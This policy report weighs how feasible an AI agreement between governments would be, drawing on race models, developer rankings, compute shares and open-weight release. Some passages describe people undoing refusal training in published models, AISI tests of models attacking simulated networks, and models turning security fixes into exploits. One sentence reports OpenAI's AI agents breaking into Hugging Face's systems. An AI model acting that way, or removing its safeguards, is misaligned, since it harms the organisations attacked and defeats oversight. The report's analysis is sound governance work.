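The chance that everyone complies also falls as the number of parties grows. If each party independently complies with probability 0.95, the probability that both of two parties comply is 0.95², or 0.90. For twenty parties it is 0.95²⁰, or 0.36. For twenty parties to reach 0.90, each would have to comply with a probability of about 0.995. *To regulate or not* (2019) reports the same effect in a model of a race among development teams. A larger group is more likely to contain at least one team that ignores safety, and that team then wins.

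The figure of 0.36 depends heavily on the assumption that the parties act independently, which is doubtful here. A technical breakthrough could tempt every party to cheat in the same year, one party's cheating could frighten others into following, and a good inspectorate could deter all of them at once. If each party still has a 0.95 probability of complying, the probability that all twenty comply could be anything from 0, if no two ever cheat at the same time, to 0.95, if they only ever cheat together. For two parties the range is only 0.90 to 0.95. The calculation also counts a single violation as failure, which is right only if one violation can do the damage the agreement exists to prevent.

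### What the race models find

Several economists and AI researchers have modelled races between competitors who have no agreement. Their results follow from assumed payoffs and risks and do not measure the actual danger from AI.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins, so a team can improve its chances by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus the team's safety level. Enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

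If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero when μ is at least en. Extra teams increase the danger because each has a smaller chance of winning, and so loses less by making its own victory unsafe. The results below use the formulas for all three cases with an enmity of 0.5.

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
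|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more risk, but the risk falls when skill matters more than cutting corners (high μ) and each team knows only its own capability. Under these conditions, only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five teams.

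Armstrong and colleagues also find that the teams are safest when none of them knows anything about any team's progress, because a team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to skimp on safety. Inspections still help the states in the repeated game because those states can retaliate, whereas the teams choose once and can't respond to what they see. Publishing everyone's progress without an agreement could therefore make a race worse, even if the same information would help to sustain an agreement.

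A more recent model, in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), also links more competitors to greater risk. In its illustrative scenario, three racing labs face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The chance falls to 53 per cent with two labs and rises to 81 per cent with four or five. The risk rises because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates for everyone, and that share shrinks as labs are added. Each lab also has more rivals to take the prize from. Gan assumes here that the industry's total hazard at a given level of research stays the same however many labs there are. If each lab instead adds a fixed hazard, labs may slow down as their number grows, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

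In this scenario, a common rule reduces the chance of catastrophe more than having fewer labs does. Cutting the field from five racing labs to two reduces the chance by 28 percentage points. Binding all three labs in the original scenario to the research level that is best for them jointly reduces it by 69 points, to 6 per cent. But the model assumes the rule and does not cover how a larger group would agree on one or enforce it.

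Having only two competitors does not guarantee safety either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models two states that repeatedly decide whether to deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A more capable version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. The state that is behind waits if enmity is moderate or it has little chance of winning, and in that case the risk rises if it catches up. If enmity is high and the state behind is fairly capable, it deploys anyway, because gambling is its best chance of winning. The risk then falls if it catches up, because it can compete using a version it understands better.

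Equal strength might have helped the negotiators of 1946, but in Stafford and colleagues' model, a close race between Washington and Beijing could be safer or more dangerous than an uneven one, depending on how hostile they are and how capable the weaker side is. The same pattern holds with three competitors. Stafford and colleagues "suspect" that adding more competitors would increase the risk if states could no longer keep secrets from one another, but they do not prove it.

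### When a larger group does as well or better

An agreement can benefit countries that don't sign it. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups often provide goods that everyone shares, because one or two members may gain enough to pay for them alone. The United States and China could, for example, fund safety research that every country used. This supports starting with two powers and weakens the objection that many other countries would remain outside. But the argument applies only to benefits that the two can produce by themselves, and their own restraint does not protect anyone from a reckless developer in a third country.

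Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, calls a treaty self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In his 1994 model, large treaties meet this test only when they achieve little more than states would have done anyway. If cooperation would bring large gains, only a few states stay in, because each is tempted to leave the effort to others. This suggests that a large and demanding AI treaty would be hard to sustain. But Barrett also showed that a treaty can change these incentives. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, restricted trade in them with non-members. This made staying outside expensive, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

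A treaty can also offer its members something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement, because each side loses something if it collapses.

If twenty parties all inspected one another, they would form 190 pairs, but with a central inspectorate they need only twenty inspection relationships. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties, which would make 18,528 pairs, and one organisation in The Hague inspects for all of them. It oversaw the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, but it did not stop Syria's government from using chemical weapons after joining in 2013. A central inspectorate therefore does more to simplify inspection than to prevent cheating.

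Two parties can also be harder to govern than many. A pair of rivals may reject a deal that benefits both because it benefits the other more. The political scientist Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that this concern matters less as more states take part, since a state that loses ground to one partner may gain on several others. Two rivals also have no third member to mediate a dispute about cheating, and either can end the agreement alone, as the United States did when it left the INF Treaty. The NPT, which has many members, remained in force after North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

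### Signatories, developers and copies

People who argue about whether AI has too many parties are often counting different things. Suppose two governments sign an agreement, ten developers work under their laws, and one developer publishes a model that a million people download. The count is two for signatories, ten for developers to regulate, and a million for copies to control.

The two-power model does have an advantage here, because an agreement between two governments is easier to negotiate than one among many, and each can more easily hold the other responsible. If each government answers for every developer under its laws, the other needs to know only which country a violation came from, and the two governments have only each other to monitor.

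The two governments still have to make their developers comply, and full compliance is less likely when there are many developers. If each of the ten complies independently with probability 0.95, the probability that all ten comply is about 0.60. An agreement between two governments raises that probability only if they use their laws and inspectors to make each developer more likely to comply. The agreement would not cover a capable developer in a third country, so the two governments would need that country to sign or some way to put pressure on it.

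Copies are different again, because their holders never agreed to anything and most have no continuing relationship with either government, so a threat to end cooperation would not deter them. How much this matters depends on what a single copy can do. If one person with one copy could cause a catastrophe, control would have to cover all million copies. If serious harm also requires a large data centre, the governments could monitor the data centres instead.

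## How many developers would an agreement on AI have to bind?

In late October 2026, an agreement on AI would have had to bind three companies to cover the strongest models, and at least fourteen to cover models that scored a little under half as high. Thirteen of those fourteen have their headquarters in the United States or China. The critics are therefore right that AI has many developers, but those two countries' governments could regulate nearly all of the leading ones.

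Two trends could change the number of developers an agreement would have to bind. Matching any given model gets cheaper every year, which lets newcomers in, but the rising cost of keeping up with the leader keeps them out.

### Three companies or fourteen

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests into a single index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, office work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter. The table below uses version 5 of the index and takes each developer's best model from the company's *LLM Leaderboard* as of 30 October 2026.

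| Developer | Headquarters | Score | Points behind the leader | Developers at least this close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | United States | 59 | 0 | 1 |
| Anthropic | United States | 58 | 1 | 2 |
| OpenAI | United States | 57 | 2 | 3 |
| Meta | United States | 50 | 9 | 4 |
| Moonshot | China | 46 | 13 | 5 |
| xAI | United States | 35 | 24 | 6 |
| Alibaba | China | 34 | 25 | 7 |
| DeepSeek, Zhipu | China | 32 | 27 | 9 |
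| Xiaomi | China | 30 | 29 | 10 |
| Ant Group, MiniMax, StepFun | China | 29 | 30 | 13 |
| Mistral | France | 26 | 33 | 14 |

The widest gap, eleven points, is between Moonshot and xAI. An agreement that set its cutoff there would bind four American companies and one Chinese company. Fourteen is a minimum, because the leaderboard also lists models from Amazon, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent without current scores, and it omits models that developers have not released.

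The ranking of AI developers changes quickly. Google ranked seventh in early September and first eight weeks later, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). By mid-November Anthropic had overtaken it with Claude Fable 5.2 (Artificial Analysis, *Comparison of Models*). An agreement that named companies would be out of date within months, so the agreement would need a rule that applies to whichever developers are ahead.

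The count also depends on the tests. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six developers scoring above 50, when the leader scored 60. Only two had scored above 50 in early June. Artificial Analysis then changed its tests, and in the October table only four developers are within ten points of the leader. Zhipu appears to have fallen from 51 to 32 despite releasing a newer model, but much of that drop comes from the new tests.

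On some kinds of work, developers are closer to each other than the table suggests. Artificial Analysis also has models produce documents for realistic professional tasks and rates them by comparing their work in pairs. Moonshot's best model scored 1856 on that test and Anthropic's scored 1866, each with a margin of error of about 26 points. Moonshot was therefore level with the leaders on office work, though it was thirteen points behind on the general index.

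### How far behind in time

A gap in time is easier to interpret than a gap in points. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, publishes a different measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one scale. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on it. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap in points can be converted into months.

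In Epoch AI's table for the end of December 2025, Google led with a score of 154. OpenAI was about two months behind on this conversion, Anthropic three and a half, and xAI five and a half. Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek were seven and a half to eight months behind. Mistral's Medium 3, released in May 2025, was about sixteen months behind.

The conversion from points to months is rough. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models of 2026 have trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points and four months. At the trend of 14 points a year, eight points would be seven months. Scores can also overstate the ability of models trained to do well on particular tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models train for tests more than other developers do. Most of the leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so the Chinese companies may be further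 behind than their scores suggest.

Epoch AI finds that no model since OpenAI's GPT-4 has topped the index for much more than three months. GPT-4 held the lead for roughly a year after March 2023.

### Where the computing power is

Compute is more concentrated than developers are. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity in large clusters and China had 15 per cent, according to Epoch AI. Germany, Japan and France, once among the leaders in scientific supercomputing, had very little. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's current share at around 11 per cent, but this measures the electrical power of the chips that Chinese organisations own rather than the performance of clusters in China.

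Ownership within the United States is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates from incomplete records of chip purchases that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. It also reports that xAI was, until SpaceX bought it, the only major company devoted purely to developing AI that owned most of the compute it used. OpenAI and Anthropic rely mainly on chips that other companies own, so a government that wanted to know what they were training could ask the chips' owners as well as the developers.

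Epoch AI points out that the best-known developers do not use most of the world's AI compute. A newcomer with enough money could rent some of the large supply outside their control.

Several developers have more than one host state because they use data centres abroad. In May 2025 OpenAI and several partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi that G42, an Emirati company, would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. In November 2025 xAI announced a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia with the state-owned company Humain. The *Financial Times* reported the same month that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres, where they could use American chips. In each case Washington or Beijing has authority over the company, but an inspector would need a third government's permission to enter the data centre.

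These sites may become more important. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the American lead as fragile, because the United States is running into limits on electricity supply, permits and public tolerance while Gulf states offer developers energy and capital. Europe 2031 assumes that by 2031 China will own about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute, Europe 5 per cent, and other countries apart from the United States 11 per cent. The United States would still own more than two-thirds.

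### Two governments for thirteen companies

The best reply to the objection that AI has too many developers is that states, not companies, sign treaties. Five of the fourteen developers in the table are American and eight are Chinese, so an agreement between the United States and China would cover all but Mistral. Using Epoch AI's database of notable models, the writer Dror Poleg finds that the two countries also account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. The database is selective and omits some national activity, but a large training programme elsewhere would be hard to miss.

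Counting every government with some power over these developers adds only four to the list. France has Mistral. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's models under both the United States and the United Kingdom because the laboratory has its headquarters in London. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia count because of their data centres. The total of six is still far smaller than the number of developers, and none of the four additions could easily build a leading model without American companies or chips.

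The two main governments are not in equal positions, however. Every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023 is American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months (ranging from four to fourteen). A limit on the most capable models would restrict American companies first, and Chinese companies only once they caught up. The same problem was worse in 1946, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb 49 months after the United States. A seven-month lead gives the United States less to lose by negotiating and less reason to expect that waiting will improve its position.

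The reply works best for an agreement meant to slow a race, because only the companies near the front are racing. An agreement meant to prevent anyone from having AI with a dangerous ability has to cover every developer that could build it, even years after the leader.

### What a fixed threshold misses

Rules meant for the leading developers often set a compute threshold. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. But researchers keep finding better training methods, so the compute needed for any given level of ability falls. If it falls by a factor of r each year and a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, an equally capable model will take 10²⁶/rᵗ after t years.

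| Yearly fall in the compute needed | After one year | After two years | After three years | Cost of renting the chips after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | $28 million |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | $5 million |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | $0.6 million |

The costs assume that a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. On the same assumptions, the original model would cost about $140 million to train. These figures cover one successful training run, not salaries, data or failed experiments, so the real cost of becoming a developer is higher. The difference between the rows is still large. Few organisations could spend $28 million on a single run, but many companies and some universities could spend $600,000.

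Published estimates cover most of this range. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, found in 2020 that the compute needed to match a well-known image-recognition program from 2012 had halved every 16 months, or fallen 1.7-fold a year. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute language models need to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year. Their 95 per cent confidence interval runs from five to 14 months, or from 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year, so the rate in the sixfold row is slightly above it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the rate had reached about fourfold a year.

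The estimates differ partly because they cover different tasks and years, and partly because they count different things as improvements. Better training data and extra training after the main run can make a model much more capable, and a measure based only on how well a model predicts text will leave out much of this gain. For example, Stanford HAI (2026), an AI institute at Stanford University, reports that the model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly ninety times fewer weights because its developers selected its training data carefully.

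The savings, however, depend on the size of the project. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce a 22,000-fold gain that earlier work had estimated for 2012 to 2023. Using small experiments and other researchers' results, they could explain less than a hundredfold. Beyond that, most of the gain they could account for came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the older design grows with the amount of compute. If later improvements follow the same pattern, small developers will benefit less than the average rate suggests, and their numbers will grow more slowly than in the table.

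Real models give a still wider range. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 2023. DeepSeek-R1, which came out 22 months later, took 4.0 × 10²⁴ and scored higher, which implies that the compute needed for a given score fell at least 2.5-fold a year. But Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, scored six points higher than xAI's Grok 3, released nine months earlier, with about one eighty-third of the compute. Better methods across the whole field are unlikely to explain a difference that large. xAI may have used its compute inefficiently, and Moonshot could learn from models that others had already published.

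The same estimates show that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations already does not cover much of the competition. DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and Alibaba's largest open-weight model of mid-2025 each took between 4 and 5 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵, also below the threshold, although it labels this estimate speculative. To cover the Chinese models, governments would have had to set the threshold about 25 times lower. They could keep lowering it as methods improve, but each reduction would cover more developers, and eventually some of them would be in countries that had not signed.

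### The rising price of first place

For a developer that wants to lead, by contrast, costs are rising. OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2023 and 1.7 million in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The six leading Chinese AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, which limits how long they could match such spending without help from the state or their other businesses.

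Suppose training methods become three times more efficient each year. A developer with a fixed supply of chips can then do three times as much with them each year, while a rival that also quadruples its chips each year can do twelve times as much. After three years, the rival's advantage in compute has grown by a factor of 4³, or 64. The first developer can now build what was a leading model three years ago, but it is further than before from being able to build the current leading model.

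So far this advantage has not kept the leading group small for long. Four developers joined within six weeks in June and July 2026 by scoring above 50, and one of them, Moonshot, entered in third place. This may be partly because the largest companies do not use all their compute to build better models. In 2025, about half of OpenAI's compute went to serving customers.

The leaders also can't keep growing at this rate indefinitely. The world's total AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute has grown faster. Epoch AI expects the top companies may take a much larger share of the total within a few years, after which their growth would depend on how quickly manufacturers can make more chips. Their progress might then slow and give others time to catch up, although their larger share would also leave less compute for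 everyone else.

Politics could increase the number of developers an agreement would have to bind, even if economics does not. Chatham House, a British research institute, argues that fear of depending on American or Chinese technology is pushing other governments to fund their own AI industries, often through military budgets. It names the European Union, Israel, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Ukraine. It also suggests that a fall in AI share prices could shift investment from the most expensive models to cheaper ones that are good enough. Chatham House calls its projections speculative and agrees that the United States and China are still firmly ahead. Its evidence mostly concerns military products and the use of AI across the economy, where a country can do well without training a leading model.

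### Countries that could have built a bomb

The nuclear order never depended on only two countries being able to build the bomb. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 names 44 states that must ratify it before it takes effect, chosen because they took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Having a reactor doesn't mean that a state could quickly make a weapon, but in 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, cited estimates that 40 or more countries had the know-how. Only ten states have built nuclear weapons, and one of them, South Africa, dismantled its own.

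About three-quarters of the states that might have built a nuclear bomb did not, because they lacked interest, found it too expensive, had an ally's protection or faced outside pressure. A long list of capable AI developers would not rule out the two-power model either, provided that most of those outside the agreement have similar reasons to hold back.

Developers now have few reasons to hold back. A bomb brings in no revenue, while a company that can train a capable model can usually sell it, and no treaty requires it to refrain. Washington and Beijing would have to change those incentives in every country whose developers reached the level they wanted to control. In late 2026, a limit on models within 33 points of the leader would have required them to win over only one developer with a published score outside their own borders, Mistral. If the limit instead stayed at today's level of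 ability while training costs fell sixfold a year, by 2029 they might need the cooperation of any country where someone had $600,000 to spend on chips and the skill to use them.

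## What does open-weight release do to an agreement between governments?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no agreement can bring that model back under control, but governments can still agree on which models developers may publish next. In 2026 the best open-weight models were roughly four to seven months behind the best closed ones. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI keep their strongest models closed, meaning they don't publish the weights. An agreement that bound only those three would therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability by about half a year. Most developers of the open-weight models close behind are Chinese, so an agreement that included China could cover them too, if it limited publication as well as training.

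### What changes on publication

Falling training costs let newcomers build an older model cheaply, but if its weights are published, they don't have to train it at all. At one byte per weight, a model with two trillion weights takes up about two terabytes and fits on a portable hard drive.

The developer of a closed model can withdraw it, as Anthropic did in June 2026. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers. The same order would have had little effect on an open-weight model, because people would have kept running their own copies.

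Publishing a model's weights also ends most of its protections, such as monitoring and bans on users. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a published model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can often undo that training. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) add in *Beyond the Binary* that users can weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they adapt it. Licence terms don't help much either. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but people in China allegedly used its models for military purposes.

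It matters for a treaty that publishing a model's weights doesn't show other countries how to train the next model. Developers of open-weight models usually keep their training data and much of their code private, so a country that downloads a Chinese model gains a capable system without becoming a frontier developer.

### Nuclear knowledge spread too

Governments gave away a good deal of nuclear knowledge. The Smyth Report of 1945 was an early example. Atoms for Peace, which President Dwight Eisenhower announced in December 1953, was a much larger one. Under it, the United States declassified reactor research, trained foreign scientists and helped many countries build research reactors. The plutonium for India's first nuclear test, in 1974, came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used American heavy water.

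By the 1960s, the basic design of a bomb was no longer much of a secret. An American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design one from public sources, and in about three years they produced a design the laboratory considered credible.

The NPT could still slow the spread of the bomb because a state with a weapon design also had to produce, move and store plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which inspectors could count. Governments can sometimes take the material back, as the United States and Russia have done with highly enriched uranium from research reactors in many of the countries they once supplied.

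Published weights spread as easily as the Smyth Report did, but they are far more useful to whoever receives them. A physicist who had read the report still needed a plant to enrich uranium or produce plutonium, whereas someone who has downloaded a model needs only enough chips to run it. The history of nuclear knowledge is therefore reassuring about AI only to the extent that running a dangerous model takes equipment governments can track.

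### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag covers January to May 2026. For each day in that period, its researchers found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The test is generous because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in just 5 per cent of simulated re-scorings. When the researchers required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

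The true lag may be longer, because companies sometimes hold back their most capable models and Epoch AI can't score a model without enough public test results. *How far behind are open models*, by the team that runs the WeirdML test, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. But yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculates from Artificial Analysis's index that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released in June, was only 3.4 months behind.

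For an agreement meant to prevent a particular harm, how far open-weight models lag in the relevant skill matters more than how far they lag in general ability. In July 2026 AISI published results for hacking. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on 70 short tasks ranging from technically minded novice to expert level. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

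AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests than the short-task results. The simulated networks also lack the active defenders that a well-protected company would have. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. But *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), an independent evaluation by the US government's testing centre, CAISI, also places the model level with Opus 4.6 on hacking, and overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

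Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer estimate, published on 16 October, that GLM-5.3, the next model in the series, lags by six to seven months in hacking. The tests differ from AISI's, so the higher figure doesn't prove the gap is widening. It may reflect a jump in April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest gains in hacking ability AISI had recorded. AISI had warned that it could not predict from its own figures whether open-weight models would match that jump.

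### How much time an agreement among the leaders would buy

Suppose an agreement slows the leading closed developers but not the open-weight developers. If the leaders are g points ahead on Epoch AI's index and advance by s points a year while the open-weight developers advance by f, the open-weight models catch up after g/(f − s) years. In the table, f is 14 points a year, the recent trend at the frontier. The values of g are Epoch AI's average gap of 8 points and the two ends of its 90 per cent confidence interval, 7 and 11.

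| Leaders' progress under the agreement | Gap of 7 points | Gap of 8 points | Gap of 11 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| They stop | 6 months | 7 months | 9 months |
| Half the usual speed | 12 months | 14 months | 19 months |
| Three-quarters of the usual speed | 24 months | 27 months | 38 months |

The leaders could not accept a complete stop for long under these conditions, because within a year anyone could download a better model than theirs. A mild slowdown would last longer but achieve less.

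These times are too short if open-weight developers depend on the leaders for progress. Developers can distill a stronger model by training their own on its outputs, and American officials accuse Chinese companies of doing so on a large scale. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios's *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment. If distillation accounts for much of the catching up, open-weight developers would slow down when the leaders did.

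Governments might instead let the leaders continue and require them to guard their models against misuse. Those safeguards are then useful only for as long as open-weight models lag behind closed ones. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability in April and an open-weight model matches it five months later, a criminal who can't get past the closed model's safeguards can use the open-weight model in September.

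Either kind of agreement would last longer if it also covered publication by the companies just behind the leaders. If American and Chinese developers all stopped publishing their strongest models, the best-placed remaining developer in the October ranking would be France's Mistral, which was about sixteen months behind the leader at the end of 2025. If Mistral published a model that far behind, the delay would be two to four times as long as the one AISI measured. However, a single release by a developer in any country outside the agreement would end the delay, and Mistral might catch up.

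### Who publishes and who downloads

The leading American companies publish the weights of some models, but generally not their best. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and launched GPT-5 as a closed model two days later. Epoch AI scores gpt-oss-120b at 141 and GPT-5 at 150. Google publishes its smaller Gemma models and keeps Gemini closed. Meta published its Llama models but launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without releasing the weights.

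Chinese companies have published much stronger models, though several have recently become more cautious. In November 2026, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reported that Alibaba had launched its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their newest models. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (Abdullahi) describes how Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety work. Z.ai released them in August after warning organisations about weaknesses in their systems.

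Models that are already public have spread widely. Ding and Anderson count Qwen among the most downloaded open-weight families in the world. Airbnb uses it for customer service, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, although the company says that most of its AI work runs on American models. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. An agreement signed now would come too late for many of these models, although this evidence does not show what share of all AI use depends on Chinese models.

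### Restricting the next release

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), developers would need a licence to export the weights of a model that meets any one of three tests:

- It took at least 10²⁶ operations to train.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, a standard measure of a model's size that roughly equals its number of weights.
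- It ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities.

The draft would also ban the export of some AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems.

The size test would have the clearest immediate effect. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the compute threshold by 20 October; the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Four, however, had passed two trillion parameters. A developer could avoid the size test by building a slightly smaller model, although the top-ten test might still catch a strong one.

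The draft is much less strict about open-weight models than these thresholds suggest. It exempts technology that is already public, which gives developers a reason to publish before the rules take effect. It also offers automatic licences in some cases involving open-source technology. Officials have not decided how they would treat a new release. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal.

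Beijing has left itself room either to encourage open-weight release or to restrict it. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that President Xi Jinping called in the same July speech for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that the government is letting the supply continue while making clear that it can cut it off. For a treaty, that ability matters more than the present policy, because most of the leading open-weight developers are under Chinese law.

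The United States has done less to prepare. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking risks of certain closed models, but it reportedly leaves out open-weight ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). Officials have considered making companies disclose their use of Chinese models but have not so far restricted that use. A licensing law could also be challenged in court, because it is unclear whether weights count as speech (Vagle, 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*). Washington could therefore find it harder than Beijing to keep a promise about publishing weights, even though its leading companies publish less.

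### Hardware and time to prepare

The largest models are too big for a home computer. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with two trillion weights needs at least 25 of them at one byte per weight. Renting 25 chips at $2 an hour each costs $50 an hour. That price would deter a casual user but not a company, a government or a well-funded criminal group.

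Many users don't need to rent chips, because hosting companies run open-weight models for a fee. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at its simulated network attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models. Governments retain some control over people who use hosting companies, because the companies can refuse customers. That control weakens as models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips improve. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that such models matched frontier performance within a year.

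The lag also gives defenders time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have an equally capable open-weight model. Anthropic has given selected organisations access to Mythos Preview for this purpose. But a repair doesn't protect users until they install it. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. A lag of six months is enough for a browser that updates itself every few weeks, but perhaps not for a hospital with old equipment.

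### The case for publishing

Outside researchers can study a published model directly instead of relying on its developer's account. AISI says some safety research, including part of its own, requires the weights. Defenders can also run and adapt the models themselves. Hugging Face, the company that hosts most published models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its head, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted by The Next Web considers this overstated, because attackers can change tactics within a week, while hospitals take longer to adapt.

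Publishing model weights also keeps prices down. An association of nearly 200 American start-ups has asked Washington not to block Chinese open-weight models, arguing that a ban would strengthen the largest American companies and reduce the pressure on them to lower prices. Tang (2026) reports this in *Cutting-off Access to Chinese Open-Weight AI Models Sparks Alarm Among U.S. Firms*, published by a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in the argument, but AISI's figures support the point about cost. On tasks that both models could solve every time, Opus 4.6 cost about $15 per task and GLM-5.2 about $6.

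Özcan and colleagues would keep many of these benefits by requiring evidence that a model is safe before its developer can publish it. Only models with serious unsolved risks would stay closed. Governments would first have to agree on what counts as evidence. In 2025 the industry had no common standard, and one company could publish a model that another would have judged too dangerous to release.

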